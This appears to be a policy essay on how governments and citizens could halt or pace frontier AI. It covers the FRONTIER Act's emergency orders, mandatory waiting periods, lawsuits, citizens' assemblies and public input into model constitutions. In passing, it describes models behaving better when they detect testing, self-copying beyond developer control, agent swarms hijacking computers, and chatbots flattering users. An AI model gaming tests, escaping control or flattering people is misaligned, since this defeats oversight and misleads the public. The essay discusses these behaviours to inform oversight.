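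The health secretary can also suspend an approved drug immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard". Joseph Califano used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug, and his successors have rarely used it. The FDA relies mostly on its power to refuse approval and on companies' willingness to withdraw a drug when it asks. This suggests that an emergency power may be of little use to an AI regulator that has few other powers.

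The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A drug in a laboratory harms nobody outside it, so regulators can wait to license it until it is ready for sale. An AI model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so a licence for release alone would come too late. A drug trial also tests one substance for a particular disease, while people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes, and its abilities change when someone connects it to new tools. Finally, a model can detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a drug cannot do.

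The FDA aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, and a developer may have replaced its model by then. An AI licence would need a faster review and narrower questions, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. It would also need to cover internal deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders in September to require independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

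### A duty to take the test, but not to pass it

The bill in Congress that comes closest to requiring a licence is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, model weights and training data (PolicySoup, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would start within 90 days of enactment, and a developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

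Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in testing before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. By itself, the bill would therefore give the government very little control over releases, since a company that cooperated fully and got alarming results could still go ahead. It would give the government much better evidence than a voluntary review does, and a later Congress could use that evidence to set a pass mark.

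### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed power to stop a model. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, having developed it from their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act.

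Federally licensed outside evaluators would monitor developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test adds up gains and losses across everyone, so a model could pass even if it enriches some people by endangering others.

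If an evaluator withdrew an earlier approval, it would have seven days to tell the developer and the Commerce Department what needs correcting. The developer would have another seven days to describe its response. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) criticised the earlier draft for leaving unclear what would happen if a developer's precautions were inadequate. The new bill addresses this for the worst cases by requiring an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. For lesser failures, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes federal minimum standards and fines of up to $1 million a day, but no separate power to order a developer to fix a particular model.

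Suppose the Secretary makes a preliminary judgement that a model from Larch, an imaginary developer, is dangerous. The Secretary can then serve Larch with a provisional emergency order. Larch would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent to wait.

Larch has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the Secretary picks the hearing officer. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons before then. A final order issued on 14 April would last 90 days, until 13 July, and each renewal would need a new finding.

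Larch could not bring an ordinary court challenge until the final order was issued, so it might spend six weeks under an order that no judge had reviewed. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would also cover later models that Larch trained largely on the banned model's outputs, which closes an obvious loophole.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be willing to pay. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for a wilful violation, which is up to ten years in prison.

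### The other proposals

On 19 November 2026 Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The bill would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A "serious" danger may be easier to show than a "catastrophic" one, depending on how the final text defines "serious".

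An order to stop a model works only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text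 and still disagreed over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress. The bill, which leaked in October, would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have to prove such a risk to a court before blocking a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision later.

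The table also includes the plan Dario Amodei published in November. A dash means the announced or reported terms contain no specific power over that decision.

| Proposal | Training | Internal deployment | Use in AI research | Release | Access | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | – | – | – | Only if the developer takes part in testing | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency order | Emergency order | Emergency order, as internal use | Emergency order | Emergency order | – |
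| SAFE AI Act (announcement) | – | – | – | Emergency stop | – | – |
| Senate draft (as reported) | – | – | – | Officials can block | – | – |
| Anthropic's leaked bill (as reported) | – | – | – | Officials can block if a court agrees | – | – |
| Amodei's plan | Officials can block risky training | Evaluators work inside the company | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Outside testing | – | The wait slows it |

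Congress has passed none of these proposals. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The calls to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models improve. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate halt.

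Amodei made a similar call on 12 September. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with desks, badges and the freedom to publish. He also asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking it.

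Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI pledged to slow development and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September company heads signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop a training run voluntarily, but OpenAI could also restart training without anyone's approval, and voters had no power to prevent it.

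Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed putting some of this into law. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

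A fixed wait would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models and needs the latest model to help build the next. It can produce about three generations a year. A 75-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 195 days, cutting output to just under two generations a year. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce 12 generations a year without the wait, but only three or four with it. Even if building took no time, a 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26.

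This makes a waiting period a good defence against a sudden acceleration. Officials don't have to prove that a model is dangerous to delay it, so a developer can't avoid the wait by disputing the evidence. However, the phrase "much stronger" leaves a loophole, because a developer could divide one large improvement into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. To close it, the law would have to base the threshold on the total improvement since the last wait, measured by tests that someone outside the company runs. Officials would also need the power to extend the wait if they found a problem, or the company could release the model anyway once the wait ended.

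### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry getting rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and Anthropic would benefit if rules kept competitors out.

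But many supporters of these rules have nothing to gain from protecting Anthropic. Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed the September letter to the Senate, which asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That claim is harder to check, and a company can make real sacrifices and still prefer rules that suit it.

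The rule's effect on smaller companies depends on how Congress defines "much stronger". If it means stronger than the best model in the industry, the wait would mainly affect the leaders and give smaller rivals time to catch up. If it means stronger than the company's own last model, the wait would also hold back those rivals, and Sacks would have a better case. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned over $50 million, which spares most start-ups. Those duties would still apply to a company like Larch, whose low revenue would exempt it from penalties under the state laws.

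The charge of capture fits Anthropic's leaked bill better than it fits Amodei's plan, though for the opposite reason to the one Sacks gives. Tech Times UK reports that critics said the bill would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. A company that writes the conditions under which the government may stop it has an obvious interest in making them hard to meet.

### Asking a court to halt development

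On 12 November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A lawsuit needs no new law and no support from the White House. Lawyers had expressed doubts about the idea in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* before the groups sued.

Anyone who sues in a US federal court to stop a model must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court counts a future injury only if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider because the fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth was too speculative.

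The AI plaintiffs have stronger evidence, because the collider's physicists denied the danger while several heads of AI companies have publicly said it is real. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 10% chance of extinction is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the test suits common harms much better than rare catastrophes.

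The plaintiffs must also identify a law the companies are breaking, and no statute forbids training a frontier model. They could invoke public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community, but a judge may prefer to leave such a large question to Congress. An order against five companies would also not bind a sixth, which weakens the claim that the court can remove the danger.

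A state government may have an easier time, since courts more readily accept that a state can sue to protect its residents. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida's attorney general is elected, so voters can judge the decision to sue. Even an unsuccessful case could be useful if it got far enough for the judge to make the companies hand over internal documents.

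### Blocking too late

An emergency power can fail because officials wait for an emergency before using it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry about the FRONTIER Act, which would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on very large dangers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that a company may never have tested its shutdown procedure.

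The FRONTIER Act's trigger can be met before a disaster happens. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain kinds of incident, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in the state laws. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model able to spread through computer networks is a present risk before it has attacked anyone. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean that a disaster is close. Congress should clarify the meaning of "imminent" in the bill, because a cautious Secretary facing a $20 billion company may otherwise do nothing.

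It would help if the law set specific triggers for presuming an imminent risk. These could include a model breaking into an outside system without authorisation, copying itself beyond the developer's control, or giving an amateur working instructions for a biological weapon in a test. The developer would then have to show that the model was safe to keep running. Because the burden of proof would shift only after a warning sign, most models would never need a licence.

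### Blocking for political reasons

The same power could be used to punish a company that had offended the president. Under the FRONTIER Act, the decision belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but also appoints that official and can overrule them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office.

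The bill puts real checks on the Secretary, who must send every order to four congressional committees within three days and publish final orders with reasons. But provisional orders can stay secret, so the public might not know for six weeks that the government had stopped a model. An order can also restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons", which could let an official choose a company's customers. Congress should require the Secretary to disclose at least that a provisional order exists and which company it names.

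Officials can also abuse the power by not using it. If an evaluator referred a model made by the president's friends, the Secretary could delay a response indefinitely or refuse to act without explaining why. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral within a week, with reasons to Congress, would make it much harder to ignore one for political convenience.

Anthropic's idea of involving a court protects better against political orders than the FRONTIER Act's hearing does. Court review need not be slow, because judges can grant temporary orders within hours. The best arrangement would combine the two, letting the Secretary stop a model at once but ending the order after 14 days unless a judge found substantial evidence of a serious danger. A wrongly blocked company would lose two weeks, which is a minor harm compared with leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare a case.

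### Acting without a statute

A president who has no suitable law for stopping a model may use one written for another purpose. Less than two weeks after the executive order of June 2026 set up its voluntary review, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models, according to the Center for American Progress. Bullock argues that, whether or not the decision was wise, the government improvised it from powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

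The FRONTIER Act would try to prevent a repetition. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could sue over any other attempt. But an official could argue that the clause did not apply by citing a different reason, such as foreign espionage or a trade dispute, and a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason. Congress could narrow this loophole by requiring the same written reasons, time limits and court review whenever an official uses any national security power to restrict a frontier model.

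## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A law can let officials stop a dangerous model, but someone must still decide how much danger is too much. Legislators could put that question to a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by stratified lottery, study the subject together and make recommendations. They could also use a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample, brief the participants, have them discuss the issue in small groups and then survey them again. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemNext, says in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that members have no campaigns to finance and no re-election to think about. This makes assemblies attractive after the AI super PACs' spending in the midterms.

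### How the lottery works

Organisers usually post thousands of invitations to random addresses. Most people ignore them, and the few who volunteer tend to have more education and more interest in the subject than everyone else. In a stratified lottery, organisers sort the volunteers by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then draw names until the people chosen match the population on each trait.

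Suppose the organizers send 10,000 invitations in a country where 30% of adults have a degree. Of the 3,000 graduates invited, 8% volunteer, compared with 3% of the other 7,000, which makes 450 volunteers. Suppose also that 20% of both graduates and non-graduates follow AI closely, and that these people are four times as likely as others to volunteer.

| | Invited | Volunteered | Seats out of 100, simple lottery | Seats with an education quota |
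|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3,000 (30%) | 240 (53%) | 53 | 30 |
| People without a degree | 7,000 (70%) | 210 (47%) | 47 | 70 |
| People who follow AI closely, from both groups | 2,000 (20%) | 225 (50%) | 50 | 50 |

The quota reduces graduates to their proper share of the seats. Each graduate who volunteered has a one-in-eight chance of a seat, compared with one in three for volunteers without a degree. But people who follow AI closely still get half the seats, because the organisers never counted how many of the volunteers did so. These people might be enthusiastic about AI or frightened of it, and either would bias the discussion.

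Organisers can set quotas for opinions too. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, matched its members to the public's level of concern about climate change. An AI assembly could do the same using the Pew question on AI's pace, giving 63 of 100 seats to people who think AI is advancing too quickly. Quotas cannot correct for a willingness to give up several weekends, since every volunteer has it. Paying members and covering their childcare helps more, because it persuades reluctant people to volunteer.

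### From briefing to recommendations

Members start by hearing from experts and campaigners. To keep the briefing balanced, organisers often ask an advisory group of people who disagree with one another to approve the materials and speakers. Members then split into small groups, each with a moderator who draws out quiet people and restrains talkative ones. The groups draft proposals, and the whole assembly amends them and votes. DemNext's *AI Governance* describes the aim as common ground among a supermajority, which is harder to reach than a bare majority but gives the sponsor less excuse to call the result divided. If the sponsor has promised to reply to the proposals, it does so after the vote.

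In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) regards deliberative polls as valuable but little more than an interactive survey, because participants cannot write proposals together. This is a fair criticism if the sponsor wants new ideas. If the sponsor already has a proposal and wants to know what informed people think of it, a poll is quicker than an assembly and its results are easier to interpret.

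### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose a deliberative poll asks whether developers should have to wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next one. Support among participants rises from 50% before the discussion to 62% afterwards. In a control group, whose members answer both surveys but do not attend, support rises from 51% to 55%, perhaps because an AI accident made the news. Subtracting the control group's 4-point rise from the participants' 12-point rise gives an estimated effect of 8 points from taking part, whereas without a control group the organisers would have attributed all 12 points to the event.

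The comparison cannot show whether people changed their minds because of the briefing, the discussion or a wish to seem reasonable in front of strangers. A shift also doesn't prove that the new opinion is wiser. But deliberation can move people on subjects where their views look fixed. At *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll of 523 American voters in 2019, support among Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%.

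### What companies have asked

Meta has sponsored the largest deliberative polls about technology, which it calls Community Forums. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to ask people how it should handle harassment in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) by Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who has spent years promoting citizens' assemblies.

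Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how to respect different cultures and how long to keep people's data. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) reported on the 2023 event for Stanford in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, participants in forums on chatbots and agents were repeatedly open to many uses of the technology as long as people were properly informed.

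In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, Cohere, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum with 503 people in India and the United States on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, "How should AI agents be used?" and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will build agents. If the sample was split evenly, the margin of error for a percentage from either country would be about six points, so a modest difference between Indians and Americans might be due to chance.

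The companies kept the power to decide what to do with the answers, which is why Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums near the bottom of their Democracy Levels. Meta has kept using the method, and Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute says that more companies planned to join a second industry forum in 2026. Landemore wants a standing institution in place of "one-off pilots". The larger problem is that the forums dealt with harassment, how chatbots should behave and the uses of agents. These topics matter, but a company could follow every recommendation on them and still train any model as fast as it liked.

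### What governments have asked

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote a vision for the EU's AI policy. EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the most important law. Its question about AI's place in European life was also so broad that officials could find support in the answers for almost anything they planned to do.

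Taiwan held an assembly that year on a narrower question, what to do about scammers using AI to imitate celebrities in online advertisements. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people from those who answered. Tang says that 85% of the assembly agreed on a package of proposals and the rest said they could live with it. That July the legislature passed a fraud law that makes platforms identify their advertisers. Few AI consultations have been followed by a law. Tang says that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year, but that figure comes from an organiser, and enforcement would have mattered whoever had proposed the rules.

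In the United States, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the Colorado AI law, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people but does not cover generative AI. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups. With only 52 Coloradans, random error on their answers would be about 14 points either way, so legislators could not tell from the poll whether a close proposal had majority support in the state. That December, two members of Congress attended a Hoover Institution symposium on public attitudes to AI, which the Stanford lab helped to organise. Reber thinks high-level American officials under both Biden and Trump have shown little interest in what such bodies propose.

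Belgium, Taiwan, Stanford, and Meta and its partners all asked about the rules for using AI. None of these exercises was about the pace of frontier development, which worries most Americans in the polls.

### Letting AI moderate

Citizens' assemblies need a good moderator at every table, and good moderators are expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say this is partly why assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members. They argue that AI could prompt people to reflect, keep discussions civil and summarise thousands of contributions, at little cost per additional participant.

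Taiwan's assembly met online in 44 groups of about ten. An AI system in each group displayed a transcript, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A group could put forward a proposal only if every member could live with it. TAIDE, a model developed in Taiwan, then combined the groups' proposals.

Tang likes this rule because drastic proposals never get past the table. That probably did no harm when the topic was scam advertisements, but it would seriously bias an assembly on frontier AI. Suppose 70% of people want to halt the training of more capable models and the other 30% could not live with a halt. A random table of ten would have a 2.8% chance (0.7 to the tenth power) of including no opponent, so only about one of 44 tables would pass the idea. A proposal to let training continue could fail in the same way. If both were blocked,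 companies would carry on as before, because they do not currently need the assembly's permission. An assembly on frontier AI should also count votes for and against the drastic options.

Summarising an online discussion is also a problem because most participants never rate most of the ideas. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) treats such a discussion as a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each idea, where each cell records whether that person approves. If 10,000 people propose 2,000 ideas and each person rates 50, only 2.5% of the cells are filled, and the organisers must estimate or ignore the rest.

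Even a full grid would not settle which ideas to show people. If 60% of participants approve of ideas A to E and the other 40% approve of F to J, a list of the five most popular ideas would contain none of the ideas the other 40% approve of. A proportional list would take three ideas from the majority and two from the minority. Software designers choose which kind of list to use, and few participants will ever know about that choice. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models also tend to leave minority views out of their summaries and to flatter the people they talk to.

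An AI company should therefore not supply the moderator for an assembly that judges AI companies. Taiwan's use of a local model avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. Organisers could also let human moderators run a few tables and check whether those tables reach different conclusions.

### What happened to the recommendations

Citizens' assemblies are nearly always advisory. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a warning that online participation gives people little influence unless an institution has committed to act. Ireland and France have tested different kinds of commitment.

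Six Irish referendums have followed from the work of a citizens' assembly or of the earlier Constitutional Convention, which included politicians as well as citizens. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015, and in 2018 they approved allowing abortion and removing the offence of blasphemy. They rejected a lower minimum age for presidents in 2015 and two amendments on the family and care in 2024. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so that defeat is limited evidence of how voters viewed the assembly's own proposal. The count of three approvals in six also excludes proposals that governments never put to a vote, such as lowering the voting age to 16.

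President Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149 after seeing them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for government by lottery, states that France has put more than 60% of the proposals into policy. The environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged by early 2021. Most of the difference probably comes from whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted. The convention's members met to grade the government's response and gave it 3.3 out of 10.

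The Irish assemblies did better when a referendum could settle the question they faced. On abortion, 64% of members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons, and 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change. The French convention produced a long list of proposals, which let the government adopt the easy ones and describe the rest as under consideration. An assembly on frontier AI would have more influence if it answered one or two precise questions, such as how long a developer must wait before using a new model for AI research.

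The sponsor's promise could also be legally binding. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council chooses subjects for assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A legislature could go further and let recommendations take effect after 90 days unless members vote them down. Elected politicians would still have the final say, but they could no longer block a recommendation by ignoring it.

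### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore set out her plan for worldwide deliberation in August 2026, after more than 200 economists and AI researchers called for urgent action by "economists, policymakers and technology leaders". She objected that they mentioned the public only as a beneficiary. Ideally, she would hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she fears there may not be time, so she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

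The fastest option is to consult people through the chatbots they already use. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers of monthly users for their assistants. The chatbots would ask people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would use the answers to draft a global constitution for AI within months, with separate results for each region where opinions differ.

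In the second tier, people would discuss that draft with one another online, with AI moderating, and correct it. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. The draft would serve as a fallback if time ran out before this process finished.

The first tier is technically feasible. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. But the result may not be trustworthy, since it would leave out people who avoid chatbots because they dislike AI, and nearly everyone in China, where the American products are not available. Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation that found that 25 frontier models often express more extreme values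 than the average person in the countries surveyed, and tend to flatten moral differences. She suggests having several models debate the draft to record which positions they abandon, but a few companies would still control all the models.

She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without discarding them. The comparison is less comforting than she intends, because the correction often took more than a century. A draft written by the companies' own products could easily become the standard the companies cite whenever someone asks for binding rules. Regulators should treat it as raw material for the later tiers, and the companies should give the unedited answers to outside researchers.

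Even the final constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which campaigners have used for decades even though governments violate it daily. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Only governments and companies can impose those penalties, so the plan depends on persuading some of them first.

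### A global assembly on pace

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for having randomly selected citizens govern AI, seven months after ChatGPT's release. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) applied the idea to how fast frontier AI should advance, a question the companies' forums had avoided. They wrote it in September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed.

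Their argument starts from mistrust between the United States and China. Each country fears that if it slows down, the other will race ahead, although both would prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each therefore needs assurance about what the other is doing, which Landemore and Tang think requires verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Outside evaluators could provide the verification, but they are unlikely to reassure Beijing if American companies engage them and they apply the companies' own definitions of risk.

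The witness would be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Rivals might believe it because neither would have picked its members, and because a farmer or nurse serving once has no career to protect. In her August essay, Landemore called the UN the natural convener of a global assembly. The UN has the widest membership of any international body and could stop the companies from controlling the process. But it answers to governments, including the two whose rivalry the assembly is meant to ease, so a separate board with its own funding would have to run the lottery and choose who testifies.

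Representation would cause trouble as well. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, India would have about 18 members, China 17 and the United States four. The US government would probably object to its small share and doubt whether the Chinese members could speak freely. The Chinese government could point out that most of the expert evidence came from American companies. Secret ballots would help with the doubt about the Chinese members, as would letting both governments watch the draw. An assembly can judge whether a pace of development is acceptable and whether the evidence about it is convincing, but inspectors have to collect that evidence from inside data centres.

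A worldwide assembly is possible. One with 100 members deliberated on climate change in 2021 and presented a declaration at COP26, though it had little visible effect on the negotiations. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor that was starting with climate and could take up AI. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to include citizens' deliberation, and published recommendations in July 2026 for how to do it. A cheaper option, listed among possible designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is to pay existing assemblies to consider AI. For instance, a standing climate assembly could examine AI's environmental effects.

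### Who controls the question and the briefing

The sponsor normally writes the question, and Meta's forums show how much this can exclude. Letting members change the question would help, but they may not know what to add. *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up unprompted in most assemblies outside a few countries. Members might reasonably talk about jobs and scams, which they have seen. So an assembly on the pace of AI development needs an explicit question about pace, written by someone other than a developer or a minister.

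Briefing materials can also steer members, as some of the French citizens complained. Organisers could measure this effect by giving half the tables a briefing written by supporters of faster development and the other half one written by their critics, then polling each half before all the members hear both sides and take a final vote. If 70% of one half and 64% of the other favoured a waiting period in the first poll, the recommendation would be fairly robust. If the figures were 75% and 35%, it would mostly reflect the briefing.

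### Whether months are too slow

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* gives the best answer to the objection that assemblies are too slow, which is to keep them away from urgent work. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because the diagnosis must be fast and may involve information that is dangerous to share. An assembly can decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an assembly could propose which warning signs should count as an imminent risk, and later review how the Secretary of Commerce used the power.

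Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would include eight to thirteen weekends, and the French convention met over seven. An assembly could therefore reach a view on a particular model within the wait if organisers had already recruited and trained its members, which would require a standing assembly with rotating members. AI tools could shorten the preparation, but Enríquez and colleagues argue that nobody can shorten the time people need to understand one another and reconsider their views.

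### Whether a few hundred people can speak for billions

The size of the population hardly affects the accuracy of a random sample. A truly random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, whether it represents a city or the world. But a small sample can miss small groups entirely. An assembly of 100 chosen without quotas has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, which is about Germany's share of the world. With 500 members, the chance falls below 1%.

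The stronger objection is that nobody outside the assembly agreed to be represented by its members. Members also learn things the public does not, so successful deliberation may move their views further from those of the people they resemble. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends showing the wider public how members reached their conclusions and passing the public's comments back to them. In Seoul, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, 50 randomly chosen residents discussed climate policy while other citizens sent in opinions online, which AI sorted and summarised for them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that similar tools helped Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

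These methods make an assembly better informed about the public, but they do not give it the public's consent. Ireland solved this by holding a referendum afterwards, so that a small group worked out the proposal and everyone else could reject it. No such vote exists for the whole world, but a global assembly could still recommend slower AI development, which national legislatures or voters would then have to approve.

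An assembly's conclusions will also go out of date. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that concluded air pollution was urgent and climate change was a problem for the distant future. Politicians might have quoted that conclusion for decades. An assembly on frontier AI should therefore set its conclusions to expire, perhaps after one year, and meet again sooner if a model does something its members were told models could not yet do.

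## Public input into how models behave

AI companies have been more willing to ask the public how a model should behave than how fast to build the next one. Anthropic publishes a constitution and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each describing the behaviour the company wants and trains its models to match. Changing a line in either document can alter how a chatbot discusses vaccines or an election with millions of people. In 2023 Anthropic tested whether ordinary Americans could write such a document.

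### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey firm's tools did not cover. The organisers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

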